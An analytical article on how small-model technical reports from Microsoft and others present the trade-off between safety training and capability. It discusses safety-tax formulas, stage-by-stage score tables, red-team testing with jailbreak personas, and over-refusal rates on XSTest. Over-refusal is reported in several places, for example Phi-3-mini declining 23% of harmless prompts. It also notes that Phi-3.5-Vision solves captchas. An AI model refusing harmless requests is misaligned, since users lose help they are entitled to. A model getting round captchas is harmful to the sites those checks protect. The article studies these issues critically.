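# How Technical Reports for Small Language Models Present the Trade-off Between Safety and Capability

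## What a safety tax is and which comparison would reveal it

A small language model is a text-generating AI system compact enough to run on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card. No agreed limit separates small from large, but most models called small have between a few hundred million and about fifteen billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Hugging Face and Apple all build them. Developers usually release a new model with a technical report, or a shorter document called a model card, that lists its test scores. Some scores measure capability, such as the share of maths problems the model solves. Others measure safety, such as how often it answers a request for help with a crime.

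Safety and capability are connected because developers make a model safer largely by training it further, and that training can have unintended effects. A model that has learned to decline dangerous requests may become slightly worse at arithmetic or start declining harmless requests too. Researchers call the lost capability a safety tax. Developers seldom state its size, and readers often can't determine it from the published scores.

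### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a very large body of text, from which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This produces a base model, which only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and an assistant built on it respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on that base model, gave the name and the dates of the presidency in two sentences and stopped.

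Post-training is everything a developer does to turn a base model into the instruction-tuned assistant that the public gets. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects example requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token.

The next step is preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. The older method trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DPO reduces the procedure to a single stage of training on the preference data, which requires less computation and is more stable.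 Many developers now add a third step, reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths, where a program can check the answer.

Safety data can enter at any of these points. In fine-tuning, it typically pairs harmful requests with refusals, while in preference data the refusal is marked as the better answer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives the full training recipe, in which safety and non-compliance account for 110,983 of the 939,344 fine-tuning prompts (12%) and about 15% of the prompts listed for DPO. The safety examples were mixed with the maths, code and general chat examples, with no separate safety stage.

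### Two definitions of the tax

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote that alignment might impose a tax, leaving aligned models weaker than unaligned ones. They aligned their models with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, ran the same evaluations with and without the prompt, and found a small loss. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, later separated this loss of performance from two other taxes, the effort that goes into alignment and the delay before release. Only the loss of performance could show up in a table of benchmark scores.

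Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, a paper on a training method called orthogonal gradient projection, give the alignment tax a formula:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

Here Φ is the score on D_eval, a set of general tests. θ_pre are the parameters of the pre-trained (base) model, and θ_safe are the parameters after one or more stages of safety alignment. A positive result means capability fell.

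For a model that a company has actually released, the trouble is how much happens between those two points. The developer has taught it to follow instructions, drilled it in maths and code, adjusted its tone and trained it to refuse. The formula charges all of that to alignment. A large gain from the maths data can bury a loss from the safety data, and a loss that came from the chat data counts as a price of alignment all the same. (The paper's own experiments start from instruction-tuned models, so they measure something narrower than its formula.)

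The narrower quantity is the safety tax, the part of the loss that safety post-training causes. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it for reasoning tasks:

$$T = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, θ₀ is the model just before safety training, and θ is the model just after. The comparison now starts from the last version without safety training instead of the base model, which is the right choice. The floor at zero is more debatable. If safety training raises the score, this formula gives a tax of zero and hides the gain, whereas Leike would count it as a negative tax.

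Researchers use the term loosely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats "safety tax" and "alignment tax" as synonyms and defines them as the phenomenon that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. This definition assumes a loss, but whether a given model lost any performance, and how much, must be measured.

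### Three comparisons

Four benchmarks are common in such measurements. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects and mainly tests knowledge. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems, and MATH is a harder set drawn from competitions. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

Suppose a developer runs one such benchmark on three versions of a model. The numbers are invented.

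| Version (invented example) | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 58 |
| Post-trained without safety data | 66 |
| Post-trained with safety data | 64 |

A base-to-instruct comparison measures the released model against the base model. Here the released model scores 64 and the base model 58, a gain of 6 points. A with-and-without comparison measures the released model against one that had the same post-training minus the safety data. That model scores 66, so the safety data lowered the score by 2 points, even though the formula for the alignment tax gives a negative tax. A reader who sees only the 58 and the 64 cannot work out this loss, because the model trained without safety data could just as well have scored 60 or 75.

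The **base-to-instruct** comparison is the easiest to make, because it needs only two models that many developers release anyway. It shows whether post-training as a whole raised or lowered a score, but not why. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked two versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B for the areas of 100 places. The base model got 88% right and the instruction-tuned model got 59%, or 58% when given exactly the same sentence to complete as the base model. Nothing in the experiment ties this large loss to safety data. The older Gemma 2 27B lost only 8 points on the same test, and Khalil and Mourad conclude that the size of the loss depends on the particular tuning run.

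The measured gap can also depend on the grading program. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 500 problems from MATH. The instruction-tuned model trailed the base model by 10.8 points under one grading program and by 0.8 points under another. They state that such comparisons do not show which part of the tuning is responsible for the gap.

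*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes adding safety data before fine-tuning. On Qwen3-4B, 5.9% of attacks succeeded after mid-training and fine-tuning, and the utility score was 75.0%, compared with 11.4% and 63.7% after fine-tuning alone. If developers adopt this practice, base models will no longer be free of safety training, and the baseline score of 58 will already include any capability lost or gained from it.

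**With-and-without.** Only this comparison measures the safety tax directly. Since the two models differ in the safety data and nothing else, a difference in score beyond the normal variation between training runs must come from that data. Sun, Liu and colleagues apply the same logic to a single training step. They compare a step that uses safety and reasoning data together with a step that uses the reasoning data alone. To a first approximation the reasoning performance lost is

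$$-\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$$

where η is the size of the step and g_s and g_r are the gradients, the directions in which the safety data and the reasoning data pull the parameters. When the two broadly agree, the safety data does no harm to reasoning. When they pull against each other the product in brackets is negative, and the tax is positive. On this account the tax depends on which safety examples meet which other examples in training, so there is no reason to expect one figure that holds for every model.

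This comparison is expensive because the developer has to train a second model that it doesn't intend to release, and ideally several copies of each, since two runs of the same recipe can easily differ by a point or so. If the developer removes the safety data without replacing it, the second model trains on fewer examples, but if other data takes its place, the result depends partly on what the model learns from the replacement. The comparison also measures only the effect of the data that was varied. It doesn't measure the effect of filtering harmful text out of the original training material, for example, because that filtering is the same for both models.

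**Stage table.** Some developers save the model after each step of post-training and report scores for each saved version. Lambert and colleagues did so for the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3:

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
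| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

This is much more informative than a pair of endpoints. It shows that the small loss in coding occurred at the DPO step, and that safety was highest after fine-tuning, then slipped while maths improved. But both fine-tuning and DPO mixed safety examples with other data, so no column isolates their effect. The coding loss might come from the safety pairs or the chat pairs in the DPO data, and the table doesn't show which.

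A table of scores after each training stage reveals a safety tax when one stage contains only safety data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide an example in *Safety Tax*, using a 32-billion-parameter model. The instruction-tuned model they started from averaged 40.76 on three maths and science tests, and 63.40 after another team had trained it to reason at length before answering. Huang and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 safety examples in which a chain of reasoning precedes the refusal, and the average fell to 56.31. The model gained more than 15 points overall but lost about 7 in the safety stage. That stage also cut the harmful-response rate, the share of test prompts that drew a harmful answer, from 60.4% to 30.8%. Using safety examples with a short fixed thought and an immediate refusal instead brought that rate down to 0.8%, but lowered the average score to 32.49, well below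 where the model had started.

Even here, the cause is not certain. The safety stage also added five passes of training on a narrow set of examples, and any narrow training might have weakened the model's reasoning somewhat. The main results don't include a run on 1,000 examples unrelated to safety, which would have separated the effect of the safety content from the effect of narrow training.

### Over-refusal

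The safety tax described so far is a lower score on a test of knowledge or skill. Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal, and Leike points out that this is a performance tax too. Benchmarks such as MMLU are poorly suited to detecting over-refusal because their questions seldom resemble dangerous requests. In many multiple-choice set-ups, the scoring program also checks only which of four letters the model rates as most likely, so the model cannot refuse. A model could therefore keep its full MMLU score and still refuse to tell a user how to kill a Python process.

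*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model refuses safe requests that look unsafe. It has 250 such prompts, 25 in each of ten types. Some contain a word with a double meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others have a harmless target or setting, such as gutting a fish or building a weapon in Minecraft. Another 200 prompts are unsafe, most of them minimal edits of the safe ones. Without these, a model that complies with everything would get a perfect result. The safe prompts expose the opposite problem, a model that is harmless but useless because it refuses everything.

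The researchers sorted the answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which the model declines and then helps anyway. Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model, run with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. An early instruction-tuned model from Mistral, with seven billion parameters, refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Adding a safety prompt made its unsafe answers rarer but raised full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%.

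XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer a safe prompt as full compliance, however inaccurate the answer is, so a model could become markedly less capable and still pass without a single refusal.

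## Microsoft's Phi-3: repeated red teaming and retraining

Microsoft released the first Phi-3 models in 2024. Phi-3-mini, which runs on a phone, has 3.8 billion parameters, Phi-3-small has 7 billion, and Phi-3-medium has 14 billion. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (Abdin, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) describes the training and gives capability scores, with a short section on safety. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety training in detail. Neither document gives capability scores for a Phi-3 model without its safety training.

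### The break-fix cycle

Haider and colleagues call their procedure a "break-fix" cycle. A red team of testers tries to make the model produce harmful output. The developers then retrain the model to fix the failures, and the red team tests the new version. Each cycle has five stages.

The first is dataset curation. The developers improved publicly available safety datasets, for instance by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write new answers. They also built their own datasets to address specific risks that the red team had reported.

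Phi-3's post-training had two steps, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then DPO. In both, the developers mixed safety data with data on other subjects, such as maths, coding, reasoning and conversation. They used each new in-house dataset in SFT or DPO, depending on where it worked better. Abdin and colleagues explain that in the DPO step, examples of unwanted behaviour served as the rejected answer in a pair. As with Tülu 3, there was therefore no point at which the model had finished all of its training except the safety part.

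In the third stage, evaluation, the developers ran safety and general quality tests on every checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and used the results to pick release candidates. In the fourth stage, the red team attacked those candidates. In the fifth, vulnerability identification, the developers listed the weaknesses that the tests and the red team had found, and used the list to guide the data for the next round. They repeated the cycle several times but don't say how many.

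Haider and colleagues argue that this repetition removed many more risks than a single fine-tuning job typically can. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team looks back on the Phi-3 work and also warns that a fix may accidentally create a new risk, which only another round of testing would catch.

The developers also ran a smaller cycle between the second and third stages of the larger one. They trained multiple candidates on different data mixes, leaving out or changing parts of the data each time. They scored the candidates, kept the promising ones, adjusted the mix and trained again before handing a model to the red team. This makes practical sense because automated tests are easier to repeat than weeks of expert review.

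This inner loop is the most important part of the procedure for studying the safety tax. The candidates share a recipe but differ in their data, and each has a quality score and a safety score, so comparing them is close to comparing models trained with and without safety data. Haider and colleagues don't describe the mixes, and all of them may have included some safety data. Even so, a mix with half the safety data would have given some idea of whether capability scores rose or fell.

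### What the red team tested

Microsoft's AI Red Team worked independently of the people doing the safety training. It tested the models by posing as two kinds of user. The "low-skilled adversary" is a typical chatbot user who asks directly for harmful content. The "intermediate adversary" knows something about how models fail and tries to get around the safety training.

For each persona, the team ran single-turn tests, with one request and one answer, and multi-turn tests, with several exchanges. Multi-turn tests matter because a model that refuses a request at first may comply later. In these tests, another language model played the low-skilled user, while human testers played the intermediate user.

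Most of this red teaming ran on the team's own software, PyRIT, which generated prompts, sent them to the model and scored the answers. People checked the scores and corrected them where necessary. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) reports that the operation took six weeks and used more than a thousand prompts in 15 categories of harm, including hate speech, violence, sexual content, phishing and election information. The categories came from Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and didn't necessarily match the ones in the training data. This makes the tests more useful, because a red team that only checks for harms the developers have already trained the model to handle will find little.

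The team also ran the same tests on Google's Gemma 7B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Meta's Llama-3-Instruct 8B. Haider and colleagues don't report those results, and they compare Phi-3 with other companies' models only on benchmarks.

### The 75% reduction

To measure the effect of the whole procedure, the developers ran a set of the red team's prompts on the model before and after several rounds of the cycle. Harmful responses fell by 75% on average. The accompanying chart covers seven categories of harm. Lopez Munoz and colleagues print a chart with the same caption, identify the model in it as Phi-3-mini, and write that harmful output fell in all the categories tested. No separate reduction has been published for Phi-3-small or Phi-3-medium.

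The percentages in the chart are higher than an ordinary user would encounter, as the developers warn in the caption, because the red team wrote its prompts to draw harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers to 20% of these prompts might do so in less than 1% of normal conversations. The relative fall is more informative than the levels, but it too applies only to these prompts, and harm in everyday use may not have fallen in the same proportion.

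A more serious doubt is whether the test was independent of the training data. The developers wrote new training data to address the risks that the red team had found, then measured their progress on the red team's prompts, so the prompts informed the training at least indirectly. Haider and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test prompts, or close variants of them, out of the training data. If they didn't, part of the 75% comes from training the model on the prompts used to test it. A fresh set of prompts, written by the same red team after the last round of training, would have avoided this problem.

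### Microsoft's internal harm tests

The developers also ran an automated test, separate from the red team's work. AI agents built on models like GPT-4 play a hostile user in a conversation of several turns, and GPT-4 grades the target model's answers. Lower scores are better in all five scenarios. One scenario measures "ungroundedness", how far an answer strays from the text supplied with the question, on a scale from 0 to 4. The other four grade harm from 0 (none) to 7 (severe), and their result is a defect rate, the share of answers at or above a set severity. That threshold is 1 for protected third-party content and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training) and 3 for continuing or summarising harmful text, so the rows of the table can't be compared with each other.

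| Test | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama-3-Instruct 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungroundedness (0 to 4) | 0.603 | 0.299 | 0.213 | 1.481 | 0.935 | 0.679 | 0.328 |
| Protected third-party content | 24.0% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 24.0% | 56.2% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Continuing harmful text | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Summarising harmful text | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.2% | 14.4% | 22.3% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
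| Jailbreak | 12.3% | 10.7% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 11.4% | 13.0% |

Haider and colleagues describe the Phi-3 models as better than or comparable to the others in all five scenarios, which is fair. Phi-3's clearest lead over the other companies' models is on protected content. Llama does somewhat better than Phi-3 when asked to summarise harmful text.

Phi-2, the previous generation, ties with Phi-3-mini on protected content and is less than three points worse on jailbreaks, although it hardly ever refuses a dangerous request, as the next test shows. A model can get a low harm score either because it recognises a bad request or because it isn't capable enough to produce a seriously harmful answer. Phi-2 also can't stand in for a Phi-3 model without safety training, because it is smaller and Microsoft trained it on different data.

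### Refusals and the claimed trade-off

Haider and colleagues also ran XSTest, the set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts used to test for over-refusal. The last column of this table shows the first rate minus the second.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% | 51.8 |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% | 70.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% | 66.6 |
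| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% | 3.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% | 73.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% | 79.1 |

From these figures they conclude that models which refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones, and they write that they observe this trade-off "across all models tested". (They label the higher refusal rate on safe prompts as the "helpfulness" side of the trade-off. This is backwards, since refusing a harmless request is unhelpful, and their own table marks lower values as better. The slip doesn't affect the numbers.)

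The table doesn't support the claim in that form. Llama refused 163 of the 200 unsafe prompts and 6 of the 250 safe ones. Phi-3-mini did worse on both measures, refusing 150 unsafe prompts and 58 safe ones. Phi-3-medium did better than Phi-3-mini on both measures but worse than Llama on both. Haider and colleagues call Llama's advantage over Phi-3-medium slight, although Phi-3-medium refused five times as many safe prompts as Llama. None of these results could occur if all three models lay on one fixed frontier, where doing better on one measure always meant doing worse on the other.

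Across all seven models, the correlation between the two refusal rates is about 0.76, but this depends largely on Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, which refuse almost nothing of either kind. Without them, the correlation is about 0.45, which could easily be chance with only five models.

A refusal rate depends both on how readily a model refuses and on how well it distinguishes dangerous requests from ones that only look dangerous. A model that refused at random would have a gap of zero in the last column, whether it refused 5% of prompts or 95%. Making a model refuse more readily without improving its ability to distinguish requests raises both refusal rates, which is a real trade-off. Improving that ability can raise the refusal rate for dangerous requests while lowering it for those that only look dangerous. Llama's lead over Phi-3-mini comes mostly from distinguishing the two better.

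According to Abdin and colleagues, Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium went through the same red-teaming process as Phi-3-mini, with identical datasets and slightly more samples. But Phi-3-small refused 26.4% of the safe prompts, while Phi-3-medium refused 12.4%. How much over-refusal a set of safety data produces evidently depends a good deal on the model trained on it.

A much larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies harmfully with toxic ones. On the OR-Bench benchmark, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both, at 0.80% and 0.16%, while the Indian model Airavata had high rates of both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. Training a given model to refuse more toxic prompts might still make it refuse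 more harmless ones, and only a comparison of several versions of the same model would reveal this. But small models don't all have to fall on a single trade-off curve, so there is no reason to regard Phi-3-mini's 23% as necessary for its safety.

Newer models rarely refuse the safe XSTest prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates between 0.4% and 2.8% for a group of commercial models that includes Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

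Llama's lead needs some qualification. Haider and colleagues don't explain how they decided what counted as a refusal, and the method affects the measured rate. In the 2026 experiments, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate across a large pool of prompts was 32.8% when a program searched for typical refusal phrases but 20.9% when judges assessed the answers, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. An error of that size could account for the 10-point gap between Llama and Phi-3-medium, though probably not the 21-point gap between Llama and Phi-3-mini. The rate also depends on the test. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 11.12% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench, far more than the 2.4% in Microsoft's table.

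### The capability scores that Microsoft left out

Safety training can cause over-refusal, but it can also reduce a model's knowledge or skill. On the second risk, Haider and colleagues write that they monitored several performance metrics to make sure safety training wasn't making the model's answers worse, and that they ran general quality evaluations on every checkpoint. They don't report any of the results, name the metrics, say which version of the model served as the baseline, or say how large a drop they would have accepted.

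Abdin and colleagues report many capability scores, all for finished models. Phi-3-mini scores 68.8 on MMLU, 82.5 on GSM8K and 41.3 on MATH. It averages 69.7 over twenty benchmarks, against 67.3 for Llama-3-Instruct 8B, a model twice its size. These results are strong, but they don't show whether the safety data lowered the scores, raised them or left them unchanged.

The missing figure would have been easy to get. To measure the 75% reduction, the developers ran the red team's prompts on a model from before the safety rounds. Running MMLU and GSM8K on that same model would have taken little work compared with training it.

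The omission can reasonably be defended. Since the developers mixed safety data into both steps of post-training, no version of Phi-3 had all of its post-training except the safety part. Haider and colleagues describe the earlier model in one place as the model before several rounds of the cycle, and in another as the model "without" safety alignment. These may not be the same, because a model from before those rounds may already have been trained on some safety data. It may also have lacked later improvements in maths or conversation, in which case a difference in MMLU would reflect those too. Moreover, the paper is about safety, and readers could find capability scores in the technical report. The quality checks presumably had some effect, since Microsoft was promoting Phi-3 on its benchmark scores and had a strong incentive to reject a candidate that had become noticeably worse.

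The first part of this defence justifies attaching a warning to the capability numbers, not withholding them. If the earlier model wasn't a clean baseline for capability, it wasn't one for harm either, yet the developers still published the 75% figure. The point about the paper's subject would be stronger if the paper made no claim about quality, but it does make one and should have included the evidence.

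The incentive argument is the best of them. It makes a large loss on the main benchmarks unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a loss of two points, and it provides little evidence about qualities that the monitoring may not have covered. Phi-3-mini, for example, passed all of Microsoft's checks but still refused 58 of 250 harmless prompts.

In one case the defence about mixed data hardly applies. The Phi-3.5 series, which followed later in 2024, included Phi-3.5-Vision, a model that accepts images as well as text. Abdin and colleagues compare it with a version labelled "w/o safety" on three safety tests, each scored from 0 to 10 with higher being better:

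| Safety test | Without safety post-training | With safety post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft internal | 7.06 | 8.16 |
| RTVLM | 3.56 | 5.44 |
| VLGuard | 4.66 | 9.10 |

If the label means what it appears to mean, this compares the model with and without safety training, which is the kind of comparison that can measure a safety tax. The same document reports Phi-3.5-Vision's results on nine single-image benchmarks, covering science questions, charts and general knowledge, but only for the finished model. Another column with results for the model without safety training would have shown the safety tax for a released product.

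Abdin and colleagues do acknowledge a trade-off in the other direction, where training Phi-3.5-Vision for capability made it less safe. The model sometimes solves captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The researchers attribute this partly to its skill at reading text in images, which it learned from ordinary instruction data.

Microsoft has published before-and-after capability scores when it had improvements to announce. Microsoft's *Phi 3 mini 4k Instruct*, the model card for a June 2024 update of Phi-3-mini, compares the original and updated versions on seven tests. MMLU rose from 68.8 to 70.9, a test of producing output in the JSON data format rose from 11.5 to 52.3, and the other five scores also improved. The losses can be found only by comparing the card's longer list of scores with the one in the technical report. TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge,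 fell from 64.0 to 61.4, HellaSwag (everyday common sense) from 76.7 to 75.3, and HumanEval from 58.5 to 57.3. The update was meant to improve instruction following and reasoning, so these losses are not a safety tax. Post-training may not be the only cause either, since the card lists 4.9 trillion tokens of training data and the technical report lists 3.3 trillion. But the card shows how a before-and-after table can omit the scores that went down.

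Outsiders can't fill the gap themselves, because Microsoft hasn't released the base models. With those, they could at least have compared the base and instruct versions. When leestevennz asked on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in *Is there a plan to release the pretrained base model for Phi-3?*, a Microsoft employee replied that the company had no such plan. In *Base model*, a similar thread that mrfakename started about the later Phi-4, a reply from Microsoft gave safety as the reason, saying that a model without post-training "can say unwanted things".

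### Phi-3.5 and other languages

Microsoft kept the procedure for its later models. According to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), every Phi release went through review and red teaming before deployment. An updated version of the safety paper covers two Phi-3.5 text models, Phi-3.5-mini, which again has 3.8 billion parameters, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which uses only 6.6 billion of its 42 billion parameters for each token.

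Phi-3.5-mini did about as well as its predecessor, Phi-3-mini, on the internal harm tests in English. Its defect rate was 11.9% for jailbreaks, down from 12.3%, and 11.9% for summarising harmful text, up from 10.0%. Reinforcement learning, as well as safety data, could have affected these numbers. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Phi-3.5-mini instruct (128k)*, lists a reinforcement learning step called proximal policy optimisation in addition to SFT and DPO.

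Small differences on these tests deserve little weight. The safety paper gives Phi-3.5-MoE a defect rate of 15.2% on protected content, while the technical report gives 10.5% for what appears to be the same model on the same test. Neither document explains the difference.

Microsoft's later *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives results for Phi-3.5-mini on a newer version of the harm test, with GPT-4o playing the hostile user. Across four categories, an average of 4% of Phi-3.5-mini's responses were harmful. When the testers added known jailbreaks to the prompts, the average rose to 7.5%, and the rate for hateful content went from 2% to 10%.

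Most of the new material in the updated safety paper is about languages other than English. In seven languages, Phi-3.5-mini continued harmful text in 0.7% to 1.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% to 3.4% for the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. The developers also measured refusals on XSafety, a collection of about 2,800 malicious prompts per language. Phi-3.5-mini refused 88.1% in German, 87.4% in French and 86.4% in Spanish, but only 69.1% in Chinese and 60.0% in Japanese.

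Microsoft's red team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well as English. The team's paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, reports that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" to the other languages, given that post-training used only English. The XSafety results for Chinese and Japanese are less encouraging. Mistral-Nemo's refusal rate also dropped in those two languages, to 70.6% and 67.3%, so the prompts or the grading may be partly responsible.

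Haider and colleagues chose XSafety because XSTest exists only in English. But XSafety has no harmless prompts, so the multilingual results don't measure how often the Phi-3.5 models refuse reasonable requests in these languages.

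## Later Phi models: scores by training stage and comparisons with rivals

Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024. It has 14 billion parameters, as many as Phi-3-medium, and was very strong at maths and science for its size. Unlike either Phi-3 paper, *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of scores by training stage, and some of the scores fall from one stage to the next.

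### Phi-4's post-training data

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 8 billion tokens. The data covered maths, coding, reasoning, conversation, the model's identity and safety, but Abdin and colleagues don't say what share was about safety. Two rounds of DPO followed.

The first round concentrates on "pivotal tokens", the few tokens that largely determine whether an answer is correct. To find them, the developers cut a solution off at successive points, let the model finish it many times from each one, and count how often it succeeds. Where a single token changes the success rate sharply, they build a preference pair from a token that raises the rate and one that lowers it. The worse token need not be a mistake. In one algebra problem, two methods were both valid, but the model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied directly.

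The second round, judge-guided DPO, trains on whole answers. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 generated answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for accuracy, style and detail.

Both rounds include a category labelled "unknown + safety data". "Unknown" evidently refers to questions that the model can't answer and that the developers wanted it to say it can't answer. The category makes up 3,000 of about 250,300 pairs in the pivotal-token round (1.2%) and 43,842 of about 841,800 in the judge-guided round (5.2%). Abdin and colleagues don't give separate counts for the unknown and safety data.

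### Reading the stage table

The developers also ran judge-guided DPO on the fine-tuned model, skipping the pivotal-token round. The table therefore covers the model with neither round, with each one alone, and with both.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | With pivotal-token DPO | With judge-guided DPO | With both (released model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 82.8 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
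| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 80.8 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter version) | 77.9 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| PhiBench (Microsoft's internal test) | 48.2 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 56.2 |
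| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Eight of the twelve scores rose between fine-tuning and the released model. MMLU gained 2.0 points, and its harder version gained 8.5. GPQA gained 8.8, and each round contributed. The 3.3-point gain on MATH came almost entirely from the pivotal-token round. The two coding tests gained 3.1 and 4.9 points, and PhiBench gained 8.0. ArenaHard rose most, by 18.7 points, but that gain is weaker evidence of improvement. A GPT-4 model judges the benchmark, and another GPT-4 model chose the better answers for the judge-guided round, so Phi-4 may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4 models rate highly.

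The other four scores fell. MGSM lost a negligible 0.2 points. DROP lost 7.3, apparently because of judge-guided DPO, which lowered the score by 11.0 points when it followed fine-tuning and by 10.6 when it followed the pivotal-token round. The pivotal-token round raised the score both times. Abdin and colleagues consider the official DROP scoring "reductive", but they don't explain how it would produce a fall of this size. The judge may have rewarded detailed answers, while DROP expects a word or a number.

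IFEval fell by 3.2 points whether the model went through either round of DPO or both. The two rounds used very different data, apart from a small share of hallucination and safety examples in each. Those examples may have caused the fall, but the DPO method is also common to both rounds and could be responsible. The loss is also small, at about 17 of IFEval's roughly 540 prompts. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that poor instruction following is a weakness of Phi-4 and attribute it to synthetic training data that concentrated on questions and reasoning, but they don't discuss the fall during DPO.

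Fine-tuning and both DPO rounds mixed safety data with other data, so no column isolates the safety data, as with Tülu 3. Unlike Tülu 3's table, this one also has no row for safety, so a reader can't tell which round made the model safer. The safety data's effect may not have been small just because its share was, since the SimpleQA score changed after the pivotal-token round, which contained at most 3,000 examples of admitting ignorance.

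Microsoft trained a version of Phi-4 without the pivotal-token round to find out what that round contributed. A similar run without the 46,842 pairs of hallucination and safety data would have measured how much those pairs together reduced capability. Testing the two kinds of data separately would have given the safety tax for the DPO part of post-training. Measuring the effect of the safety examples in the fine-tuning data would have required another run.

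### When a lower score is better behaviour

SimpleQA questions are so obscure that small models answer only 5 to 10% correctly. One question is how many more votes Freeman Freeman-Thomas won than George Sandys in the 1906 Bodmin by-election. Without special training, Phi-4 almost always made up a plausible answer when it couldn't give the correct one, rather than declining to answer.

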